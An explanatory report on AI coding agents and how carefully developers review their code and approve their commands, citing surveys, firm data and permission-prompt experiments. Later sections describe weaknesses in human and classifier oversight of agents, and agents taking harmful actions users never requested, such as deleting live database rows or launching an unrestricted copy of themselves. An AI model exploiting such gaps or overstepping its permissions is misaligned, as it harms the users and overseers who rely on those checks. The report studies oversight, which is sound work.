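# AI code-suggestion tools such as GitHub Copilot and the risk of running unreviewed machine-written code

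## How does an AI suggestion become a running program?

A code-suggestion tool proposes code to a developer using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. GitHub Copilot was the first to reach a mass audience. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share software projects, announced it with OpenAI in June 2021 and began selling subscriptions a year later. Early versions completed lines and short functions. Newer tools, called coding agents, start from a written description of a task, edit many files, run commands and return a complete change. Copilot's main rivals in this category are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

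Developers accept and run a great deal of AI-suggested code, often after little checking. The code may contain a mistake that an attacker later exploits, or it may do damage as soon as it runs. An outsider may have influenced what the model wrote. More speculatively, a model with aims its makers never intended could use unread code to reach systems well outside its task. How serious these risks are depends partly on the points at which someone can review the code before it runs.

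### How the tool produces a suggestion

As a developer types, Copilot's editor extension collects the code around the cursor, often parts of related files, and any standing instructions the project keeps for the tool. It sends this material to a model on a remote server. The model generates a continuation piece by piece, at each point favouring what is likely given everything before it, and the editor displays the result. *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a page in Microsoft's manual for the Visual Studio Code editor, describes dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor, which the developer can accept in full or in part, or ignore by typing on. Copilot also offers "next edit" suggestions, which predict where the developer will want to make the next change and what it should be.

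In GitHub's example for newcomers, the user types the first line of a JavaScript function called calculateDaysBetweenDates, Copilot suggests the whole body in grey, and the user presses Tab to accept it. GitHub explains that a plain English comment describing what the code should do also works as a prompt.

Nothing in this procedure runs the code to see whether it works. OpenAI trained the original Codex, the model behind the first Copilot, on public code that included 159 gigabytes of Python. In Copilot's early days, GitHub reported that the tool filled in the body of a Python function correctly 43% of the time on the first attempt and 57% of the time when allowed ten attempts. Current models do far better, partly because their makers also train them on tasks with automatic tests. That training makes suggestions more likely to be right, but it doesn't test the particular suggestion a programmer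 sees.

### From completion to cloud agents

With inline completion, the developer still decides how the program is structured, and the suggestions are usually short enough to read at a glance. Chat gives the developer somewhat less control. The developer asks a question in a side panel, receives a block of code with an explanation, and inserts the code into the project.

In agent mode, which GitHub announced for Copilot in February 2025, the developer states a task and the tool edits files, runs commands on the developer's own computer, reads any error messages and tries again. It may ask for approval before running some of those commands. GitHub instructs users to review the generated files and select "Keep", which accepts every change in them with one click.

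In May 2025 GitHub added a cloud agent. The developer assigns it a task, and it starts a temporary machine on GitHub's servers, does the work there and opens a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for review before it joins a project. The developer doesn't have to watch any of this. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October 2026 a single cloud session could move between the web, the editor and the command line. GitHub had also launched Copilot Fusion, which chooses the model or mix of models for each step of a task, so one change can contain the output of several models.

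A cloud agent works more autonomously than an agent in the editor but can expose the developer's machine to less risk, because it does its early work on a computer that GitHub discards afterwards. The agent in the editor runs its commands on the developer's own machine, among the developer's files and passwords.

### One suggestion, from keystroke to production

Suppose the developer accepts GitHub's date function, and the suggested body relies on a package, which is code that somebody else has published for reuse. Pressing Tab only puts text into a file. At this point only the developer can check the code, and they may have little time to do so. Many web projects use a development server that reloads the program whenever a file changes, and editors can save files automatically. When both are in use, the code can run seconds after the developer accepts it, without a separate decision to run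 it.

A program's privileges, the permissions that the operating system grants it, determine what it can do when it runs. On an ordinary laptop, a program inherits most of the privileges of the person who started it. A function that counts days needs no access to files, but it can still read nearly everything the developer can read, including saved keys to the company's servers, and it can send data over the internet. A sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and accounts running code can reach, would reduce this access considerably, but the developer or the tool has to set one up.

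The function will not work until the package is installed, so the developer or the agent runs an installation command. The package manager then downloads the package and any others it depends on, sometimes dozens. Some of these packages contain scripts that run during installation, with the privileges of whoever ran the command. Some package managers now block these scripts unless the developer allows them. The developer could read the package's source code first, and the public registry that hosts it may scan for malware, but neither check is part of accepting the suggestion, which showed only the package's name.

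The next step is to run tests, small programs that call the function with known inputs and check its answers. This executes the new code again, still with the developer's permissions. Tests catch only the failures that their author thought of, and with a coding agent that author is often the model that wrote the function. They are a weak check for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to do something the software's owner did not allow. For example, a function that looks up hotel bookings by pasting a visitor's text straight into a database command can return the right booking in every test and still let a visitor run their own database commands. Security researchers call this SQL injection. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness that most studies in this field use to classify their findings.

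So far, everything has happened on the developer's computer. The developer then opens a pull request, where colleagues can see which lines the change adds and removes, comment on them, and approve or reject the change. This is usually the first formal code review. A project's rules may require approval from someone other than the author, but a person working alone can merge the change (add it to the project) without anyone having read it. Reviewers see the date function and a line naming the new package, but usually not the package's own code.

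Opening the pull request commonly also starts an automated build. A server fetches the proposed code, installs the packages afresh, assembles the program and runs the tests, often before any colleague has looked at the code. The code now runs with the build system's privileges, which in some projects include keys for publishing new releases. Hosting services usually withhold such keys when the pull request comes from an outsider. The build is also a natural time to scan the code for known kinds of vulnerability or for passwords left in by mistake. According to Plushcap's (2026) summary of a GitHub blog post, Copilot's cloud agent runs both kinds of scan earlier, and reviews its own changes, before the user reviews them.

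After the merge, the organisation deploys the program by copying it to the servers its customers use. The code runs there under one of the organisation's accounts, often with access to live data, and takes input from strangers. Engineers can release it to a few users first and watch for errors. A flaw that remains at this stage affects people who had no part in choosing the AI tool.

By the time a colleague reviews the pull request, the code may have run many times on the developer's machine and at least once on the build server. Formal review protects the shared project and its users, and it can catch a flaw like SQL injection in time because that flaw does no harm until someone attacks the live system. But review comes too late to protect the developer from code that deletes files or copies passwords as soon as it runs. Only a sandbox, or reading the code before its first run, could have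 prevented that damage. The cloud agent moves the first runs off the developer's machine, but a developer who downloads its branch to try it out faces the same risk.

### Vibe coding

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting AI-written code without reading it. Karpathy's post on X described telling the model what to build and coming to "forget that the code even exists". "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," Karpathy wrote. (A diff shows the lines added and removed.) When an error message appeared, Karpathy pasted it back to the model without comment, which usually fixed the problem. Karpathy thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

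The term "vibe coding" spread well beyond weekend projects, and Collins English Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025. In vibe coding, the developer leaves the code largely unread, so an engineer who studies and understands every line a model wrote is not vibe coding, though some people now apply the term to any programming with AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected to the term in June 2025 because it suggests that engineers who use these tools simply accept whatever comes out. Experienced programmers do sometimes vibe code in Karpathy's sense. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used the method for a visualisation tool in a hobby audio project, and explained in the project's notes that he did so because his knowledge of Python was limited.

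In vibe coding, the developer skips reading the code, but the other steps in the sequence above stay the same. Tests may still run, and a colleague may still review the pull request. A personal project may have neither, which leaves only the check of whether the program appears to work.

### How much code takes this route

Companies' and survey firms' figures on the use of these tools measure different things. Microsoft (2026) told investors on 29 July that GitHub Copilot had 50 million users, but did not define a user. Windows Report's *GitHub Copilot Hits 20 Million Users as AI Coding Market Heats Up* pointed out that the company's figure of 20 million a year earlier covered everyone who had ever tried the tool. The newer figure may well do the same. There are far fewer paying customers. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* put them at 4.7 million in January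 2026, up 75% in a year.

Activity on GitHub gives a better idea of how much work the agents do. Microsoft said in July that one in three pull requests "involves an agent", which could include an agent that merely commented on a person's work. GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), uses a narrower measure, counting only pull requests whose first draft was written by an agent. Their share rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests, each of which a person could in principle read, more than doubled in half a year. EconoTimes also notes that the report counts activity and does not assess the quality of the software.

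The most quoted figure for the share of code that AI writes comes from Google. In Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), a post from April, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024. Pichai's post does not explain how Google measures the share, which could change a good deal depending on whether a line that an engineer began and the tool finished counts as AI-generated.

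JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Claude Code led with 39% of developers, while Copilot had fallen from 29% to 21% in a year. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), respondents estimated how they had produced the previous month's code for work. On average, they attributed about 47% of it entirely to agents, 38% to their own writing with AI assistance, and 27% to their own unaided writing.

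Those averages add up to 112%. Respondents chose ranges such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range in its calculations, so the figures are approximate. They also depend on how well people remember a month of work. JetBrains sells its own agent, though it weights the sample to avoid favouring people who know its products. The spread is probably more informative than the average. About 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code, and one in five wrote nothing without AI help. Heavy use was about twice as common in China, Japan and South Korea as in Europe. It was also more common among senior developers than among juniors, which matters because senior developers often review other people's changes.

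The surveys and activity counts don't record whether anyone read the code before it ran. Google says the code was "approved by engineers," but that could mean anything from a single click to an hour of careful study.

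## How carefully do developers check AI-written code?

Copilot's early users read its suggestions a few lines at a time. In the tool's first two years, developers accepted between a quarter and a third of the suggestions they saw, according to GitHub's usage data, but that rate doesn't show how closely they read the code they kept. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Reading Between the Lines*, first released in 2022. They recorded 21 programmers using Copilot, then asked each of them to watch the recording and label what they had been doing at each moment. The programmers spent about a fifth of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity. Sometimes they accepted a suggestion and only then read it closely.

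Coding agents make code harder to check because the developer starts reading only after the agent has made all the decisions. Most of the newer evidence concerns whole changes written by agents, and it is mixed.

### Why checking weakens

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Psychologists studying it in aircraft cockpits found that pilots with an automated warning system could miss problems the system failed to flag. A developer whose tool has been right fifty times in a row has a sensible reason to read the next suggestion faster. But a good tool's mistakes tend to be rarer and harder to spot, so the developer gets less practice at finding them.

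*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compares the habits of 669 developers across 103 software projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the decline to wider trends in the profession. Testing habits improved slightly where agents were in use. Developers in the comparison group may have used Copilot or a chatbot privately, so AI could still be behind the wider trend. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that adding an agent to a project quickly makes its developers careless.

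Machine-written code is also hard to judge by its appearance. Reviewers have long taken untidy layout and muddled names as signs that a colleague was struggling, but a model's code is usually neat whether or not it is correct. Cat Wu, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic, said that "it only takes one engineer, one prompt, to put out a plausible-looking PR" (a pull request), as quoted in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #95* (panicdev, 2026).

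The person who writes code knows which alternatives they rejected and why a strange-looking line is there. A reviewer has to work this out from the code or ask the writer. When an AI agent wrote the code, the colleague who submitted it may not know either.

Developers under time pressure may be tempted to rely on a passing test instead of reading the code, because a test is quick and shows that the code does at least one thing correctly. How much it proves depends on the test. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three types for checking an agent's work. End-to-end tests operate the whole program as a user would, property tests check that a rule holds across many generated inputs, and differential tests compare the output of two versions of a program. All three cover far more cases than a test with a single known answer, but they can still miss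 a vulnerability that nobody thought to test for.

The amount of code also makes careful review harder. Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent can produce a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year, and that customers complained that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". At Anthropic itself, according to panicdev, only 16% of pull requests received substantive review comments before the company introduced an AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards.

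### What developers say they do

Surveys show that developers use these tools heavily but don't much trust them. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses to its 2025 survey. Its article *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 80% used AI tools, but only 29% trusted the accuracy of the output, down from 40% in previous years. Two-thirds said they were spending more time fixing code that was "almost right". Nearly 72% said that vibe coding was not part of their professional work.

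Sonar, a company that sells tools for finding faults in code, published a survey on this in January 2026. About 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it, which means saving it to the project's history.

Both surveys have weaknesses. Stack Overflow's respondents chose to take part, and the company has a stake in the answers because it promotes its site as a place to get human-verified help with AI-written code. Sonar also has a stake, since it sells the kind of checking that its respondents admit to skipping. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes Sonar's sample as 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year, so the survey missed people who distrust AI enough to avoid it. "Always" is also a strict standard,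 and the 48% excludes people who read everything except one-line fixes as well as people who read nothing. But people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true share who always check could well be lower.

FoxxeLabs' *At Code with Claude, Nearly Half of Developers* describes an informal poll at an Anthropic developer event in London in May 2026. Almost half the audience raised their hands when asked whether they had shipped a pull request in the past week that Claude had written entirely. Most of them kept their hands up when asked whether they had done so without reading the code at all. This shows that some working developers ship unread code and will admit it in front of their peers, but an audience of Claude enthusiasts does not represent the profession well, and nobody asked what the code was for.

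Reviewers' complaints about colleagues who don't check AI-written code should also be discounted somewhat. Cate (2026), an experienced engineering manager, describes constantly hearing about people who are "uncritically hitting enter" in the blog post *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*. But Cate also asks how much of this is grumpiness, because "AI slop" has become a new way of saying "I didn't like it".

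### What company records show

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that pull requests now take longer to pass and draw more objections, which suggests that companies have not largely given up on review. The two Harvard economists obtained records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the activity of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, pull requests, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work.

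Firms that adopt AI may differ from firms that don't, so comparing them directly would mislead. Chen and Stratton instead compared firms that adopted at different times, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. If one firm adopts coding agents in spring and a similar firm follows in autumn, the later firm's summer results provide an estimate of what would have happened at the earlier firm without agents. The method assumes that the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and trials has little to do with its growth.

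After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote much more code, but the firms finished little more work. Reviews took longer and reviewers commented more. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version of Chen and Stratton's study, reports that the share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, although the average pull request did not grow. Chen and Stratton found larger main effects in their November version, which includes data to August 2026 and is summarised in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

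| After firms adopted coding agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Jira tasks completed | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The November version separates active review from time spent waiting and finds that active review took 58.5% longer, so queues alone don't explain the longer wait for approval. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms also moved people into review, with labour spent on it rising 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell 22.7%. Developers who were approving changes without checking them would have no reason to spend more time on each one or to reject twice as many.

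The figures don't clearly show why reviewers object more often. Agents may produce worse first drafts, and firms may have tightened their rules. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-written changes caused outages. Some of the additional comments may come from AI review tools, which nearly 80% of the firms had adopted, though people still did most of the reviewing.

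Woodruff, a software developer and author, had argued days earlier that review in most teams was turning into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff still cautioned that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Woodruff also cautioned that the number of bug reports per developer, which did not change significantly, is a poor measure of serious failures, on which the paper has no data. Jellyfish's records cover only what happens around a pull request, so they can't show whether the developer read the code before running it on their own machine, and they leave out people who work alone and never ask for a review.

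Firms now have a strong reason to speed up review. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by making review only look faster, for example by letting one AI model approve another's work, and that their dashboards will not distinguish this from a real improvement.

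Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern among GitHub developers. AI had a large effect on writing code, but the effect shrank at later stages, where people review and release the code.

### Public projects on GitHub

Open-source projects have no manager to insist on review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of pull requests in a large collection of these projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Developers seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work unchecked.

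That is encouraging, but the human reviewer is sometimes the developer who set the agent to work. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code does if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Either view is reasonable, because the developer didn't write the code but did choose the task, wants it finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

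Projects also merged agents' changes several times faster and discussed them less. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found that their oversight weakened over time, as they approved more and commented less. Both results could be true, since more projects may now require someone to review an agent's code while each reviewer gradually checks less carefully.

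Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog articles and Reddit discussions about code review to find out what might explain such conflicts. They concluded that agents have no fixed effect on review quality, which depends on the expertise of the people involved and how the team organises the work. Their sources are opinions, and some may be AI-written, so the conclusion is a theory that others still need to test.

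### A team that leaves most of the reading to machines

The Claude Code team has gone further than most in redesigning review. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (October 2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, call the question of whether a human read the code an "imprecise proxy". They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, is best placed to catch it.

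Suppose Claude has written a fix. Before opening a pull request, it runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the conversation that produced it. Once the pull request is open, a server builds the program and tests it on several operating systems, and any failure blocks the merge. Several AI agents then search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the system keeps only those voted real. A separate AI review checks for security problems, and unresolved findings from either review also block the merge.

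Next, an automated classifier estimates the change's risk and determines whether it needs approval from two people, one or none. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a critique by a pseudonymous developer, these include billing and the component that updates the program on users' computers. After approval, the system runs the checks again on the latest version of the whole program. Anthropic's employees use the new code before the public does, and the team releases it gradually so that it can switch off or undo a change that causes problems.

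The team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in incidents or reverts (merged changes that the team has to undo). From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

Those results are good but leave room for doubt. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by 40%, the team was undoing about 20% more changes in September than in June. Anthropic also released new models over the summer, so part of the improvement may come from better code rather than better review. And a revert requires someone to notice a problem. A crash will show up quickly, but a vulnerability can go undetected for years, so a three-month drop in reverts is weak evidence that the code is secure. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the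 method. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reported that in November the company launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub.

paddo objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. Several votes from one model aren't independent, because they may all miss the same problem. In paddo's own tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time. paddo also has models from other companies review code after Claude has, and found 51 such reviews in five weeks of logs. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug, including a flaw that let one user read another user's files.

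The true rate of missed bugs is probably lower. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one of which accounted for 12 of the 29 cases, and developers had sometimes added new code between the two reviews. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. Claude, the model under test, also decided which findings were right, so the count depends on its judgement. Even so, a team that relies on AI reviewers has good reason, based on these logs, to try a model from another company, which costs little.

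AI reviewers can also keep finding things to change. One of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the team now stops the process after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also tests its AI reviewers against past incidents and drops any change to a reviewer's instructions or model that doesn't improve the score.

Osmani, Lunt and Wang acknowledge that review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code through the team. Machine review spreads much less of that knowledge. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) drew attention to the Claude Code team's statement that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. That is true of most large programs, but people who build one by hand usually know their own part well. Firms depend on that knowledge when they choose reviewers. In Chen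 and Stratton's November data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. The Claude Code team still sends its riskiest changes to a person, who will review them less effectively if they have seldom read the surrounding code.

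## Do developers read the commands they approve?

Code review covers the code an agent writes, but not the actions it takes along the way, such as running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A command can delete a folder or send a password to an outside server without leaving any trace in the code that reviewers see. One common protection is action approval, in which the agent asks the developer for permission before acting. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined.

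Approving a command is in some ways harder than reviewing code. A code reviewer has a finished diff and can come back to it later or ask a colleague. A developer approving a command has to predict what it will do, usually from a line or two of text and in the middle of other work.

Sometimes developers can't tell from a command's text whether it is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run "cargo build", the usual command for building a Rust program. If one of the project's packages is malicious, its build script can read the developer's private login key and change their command-line settings. The request shows only "cargo build", so even a careful reader would probably approve it.

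When the text does reveal the danger, the developer still has to read it. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of approval requests in Claude Code. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from answering so many. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), two companies that make agents, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when the US government's standards institute consulted them on agent security.

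### What the usage data show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval before starting work. Anthropic concludes that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

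A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that developers don't read the commands, because most commands are harmless. If one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests and someone who never read them would approve 100%, so the rate barely separates the two. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that rules on requests by OpenAI's Codex to act outside its sandbox. In a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed the reviewer's permission. It examined every request, approved 713 and refused 7. Its approval rate of 99% was higher than the 97% of Claude Code's users. The two tools don't ask about the same things, since Codex asks only to act outside the sandbox, but the comparison shows that a 97% approval rate is compatible with careful reading.

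The contrast with plans is more suggestive, but developers may object to a plan for reasons that don't apply to a command. They may prefer a different design, for example, which is unrelated to safety. Still, the 39% shows that these users do object when they find something to disagree with in a request.

Users' settings are better evidence because they show people choosing not to see the prompts at all. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing any command, because the agent can write and run a Python script to do almost anything. It isn't entirely clear whether these are percentages of all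 active users or only of those with a rule. Nearly half of all active users had effectively switched off the prompts for shell commands in the first case, and about a quarter in the second.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the checks off. OpenAI also found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings permanently allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions.

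Some of these people were probably working in a sandbox, where a bad command can do little damage, and Anthropic doesn't say how many. But the 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that still appeared under these settings, so the share of commands that ran without anyone considering them was higher than the rate implies.

### An experiment with a planted command

To measure attention, researchers need a request that the developer ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

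The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with its permission classifier, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
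|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught six of the 116, but they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes. Commands that looked harmless to the classifier probably tended to look harmless to people as well, which makes an inattentive person an especially poor backup for it.

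When the classifier blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer approach but sometimes asks the user for permission to run it. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so users who paid as little attention to these requests would undo most of the classifier's benefit. Users may well think harder about a rare request that follows a block than about a routine prompt, but the experiment didn't test this.

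The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people using coding agents. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Someone who clicks through quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have contained more hasty people to begin with. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random.

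Fatigue can't explain most of the dangerous approvals either. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had answered many prompts. They may not have understood the commands, or may have decided from the start that the prompts didn't matter.

The testers had some reason to think so. The files weren't theirs, they were being paid to complete a coding task, and it is reasonable to assume that nothing can go badly wrong in a practice environment. Developers might look harder when their own work is at stake. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic has not published the commands or said how many different ones the vendor used, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

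Anthropic also had a reason to want manual approval to look bad, since it published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Simon Willison, a developer who often writes about the security of AI tools, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that "confirmation fatigue is real" but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

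The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. But they would have to catch them at more than six times that rate to match the classifier's performance on these commands.

Anthropic also studied real work, using a model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own settings, and people who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such actions occur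 in ordinary ones.

### When people do refuse

People caught far more in a study where the requests were clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised. The 34 participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

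Yan's participants had several advantages over a developer using a coding agent. Each prompt described the action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused. Participants also had no other task to finish while supervising the assistant.

Participants' answers depended heavily on the action. About a fifth approved a public post saying the user was travelling, while 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would find that call helpful, so it is debatable whether approving it was a failure of oversight. Participants seem to have judged whether they would mind the result, which is easier to do for a phone call than for a shell command.

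Yan also tested whether people do better when they answer fewer prompts. Another 35 participants first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action.

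The comparison is rough because participants with rules saw only the actions that their own rules referred back to them, and Yan recruited some of these participants later, without random assignment. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that reducing the number of prompts will restore attention by itself. People who have just set up rules may feel that the rules are already protecting them.

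### Careful reviewers of code are not always careful with commands

Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still be less careful about the actions they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

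Respondents counted as careless if they approved even one of the survey's seven types of action without close review, which is a low bar. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Wu and colleagues accept that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. That is easier to defend for a routine web request than for reading a file of passwords.

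Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to give unchecked approval to four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Commands rarely come with anything similar. The nearest equivalent is a log of what the agent did, and only 20% of respondents said they kept or checked one.

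Among developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were aware of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how the survey had reached them. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high in the aware group (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or cause other serious harm, also reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

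The survey doesn't establish that warnings make developers careless. The unaware group had only 46 people, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether awareness or free approval came first. People who approve freely may have learned about the risks from having more incidents of their own. They may also rely instead on watching the agent closely as it works.

The survey has other limits. Its answers are self-reported, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the original submissions as incomplete, duplicated, completed too quickly or otherwise suspect. It also didn't ask whether developers had set rules to approve some commands automatically. A developer whose rules cover most commands sees few approval requests, and could truthfully report paying close attention to those few.

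### Why people say yes

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their decisions and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Familiarity was the main reason people gave for paying less attention. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.

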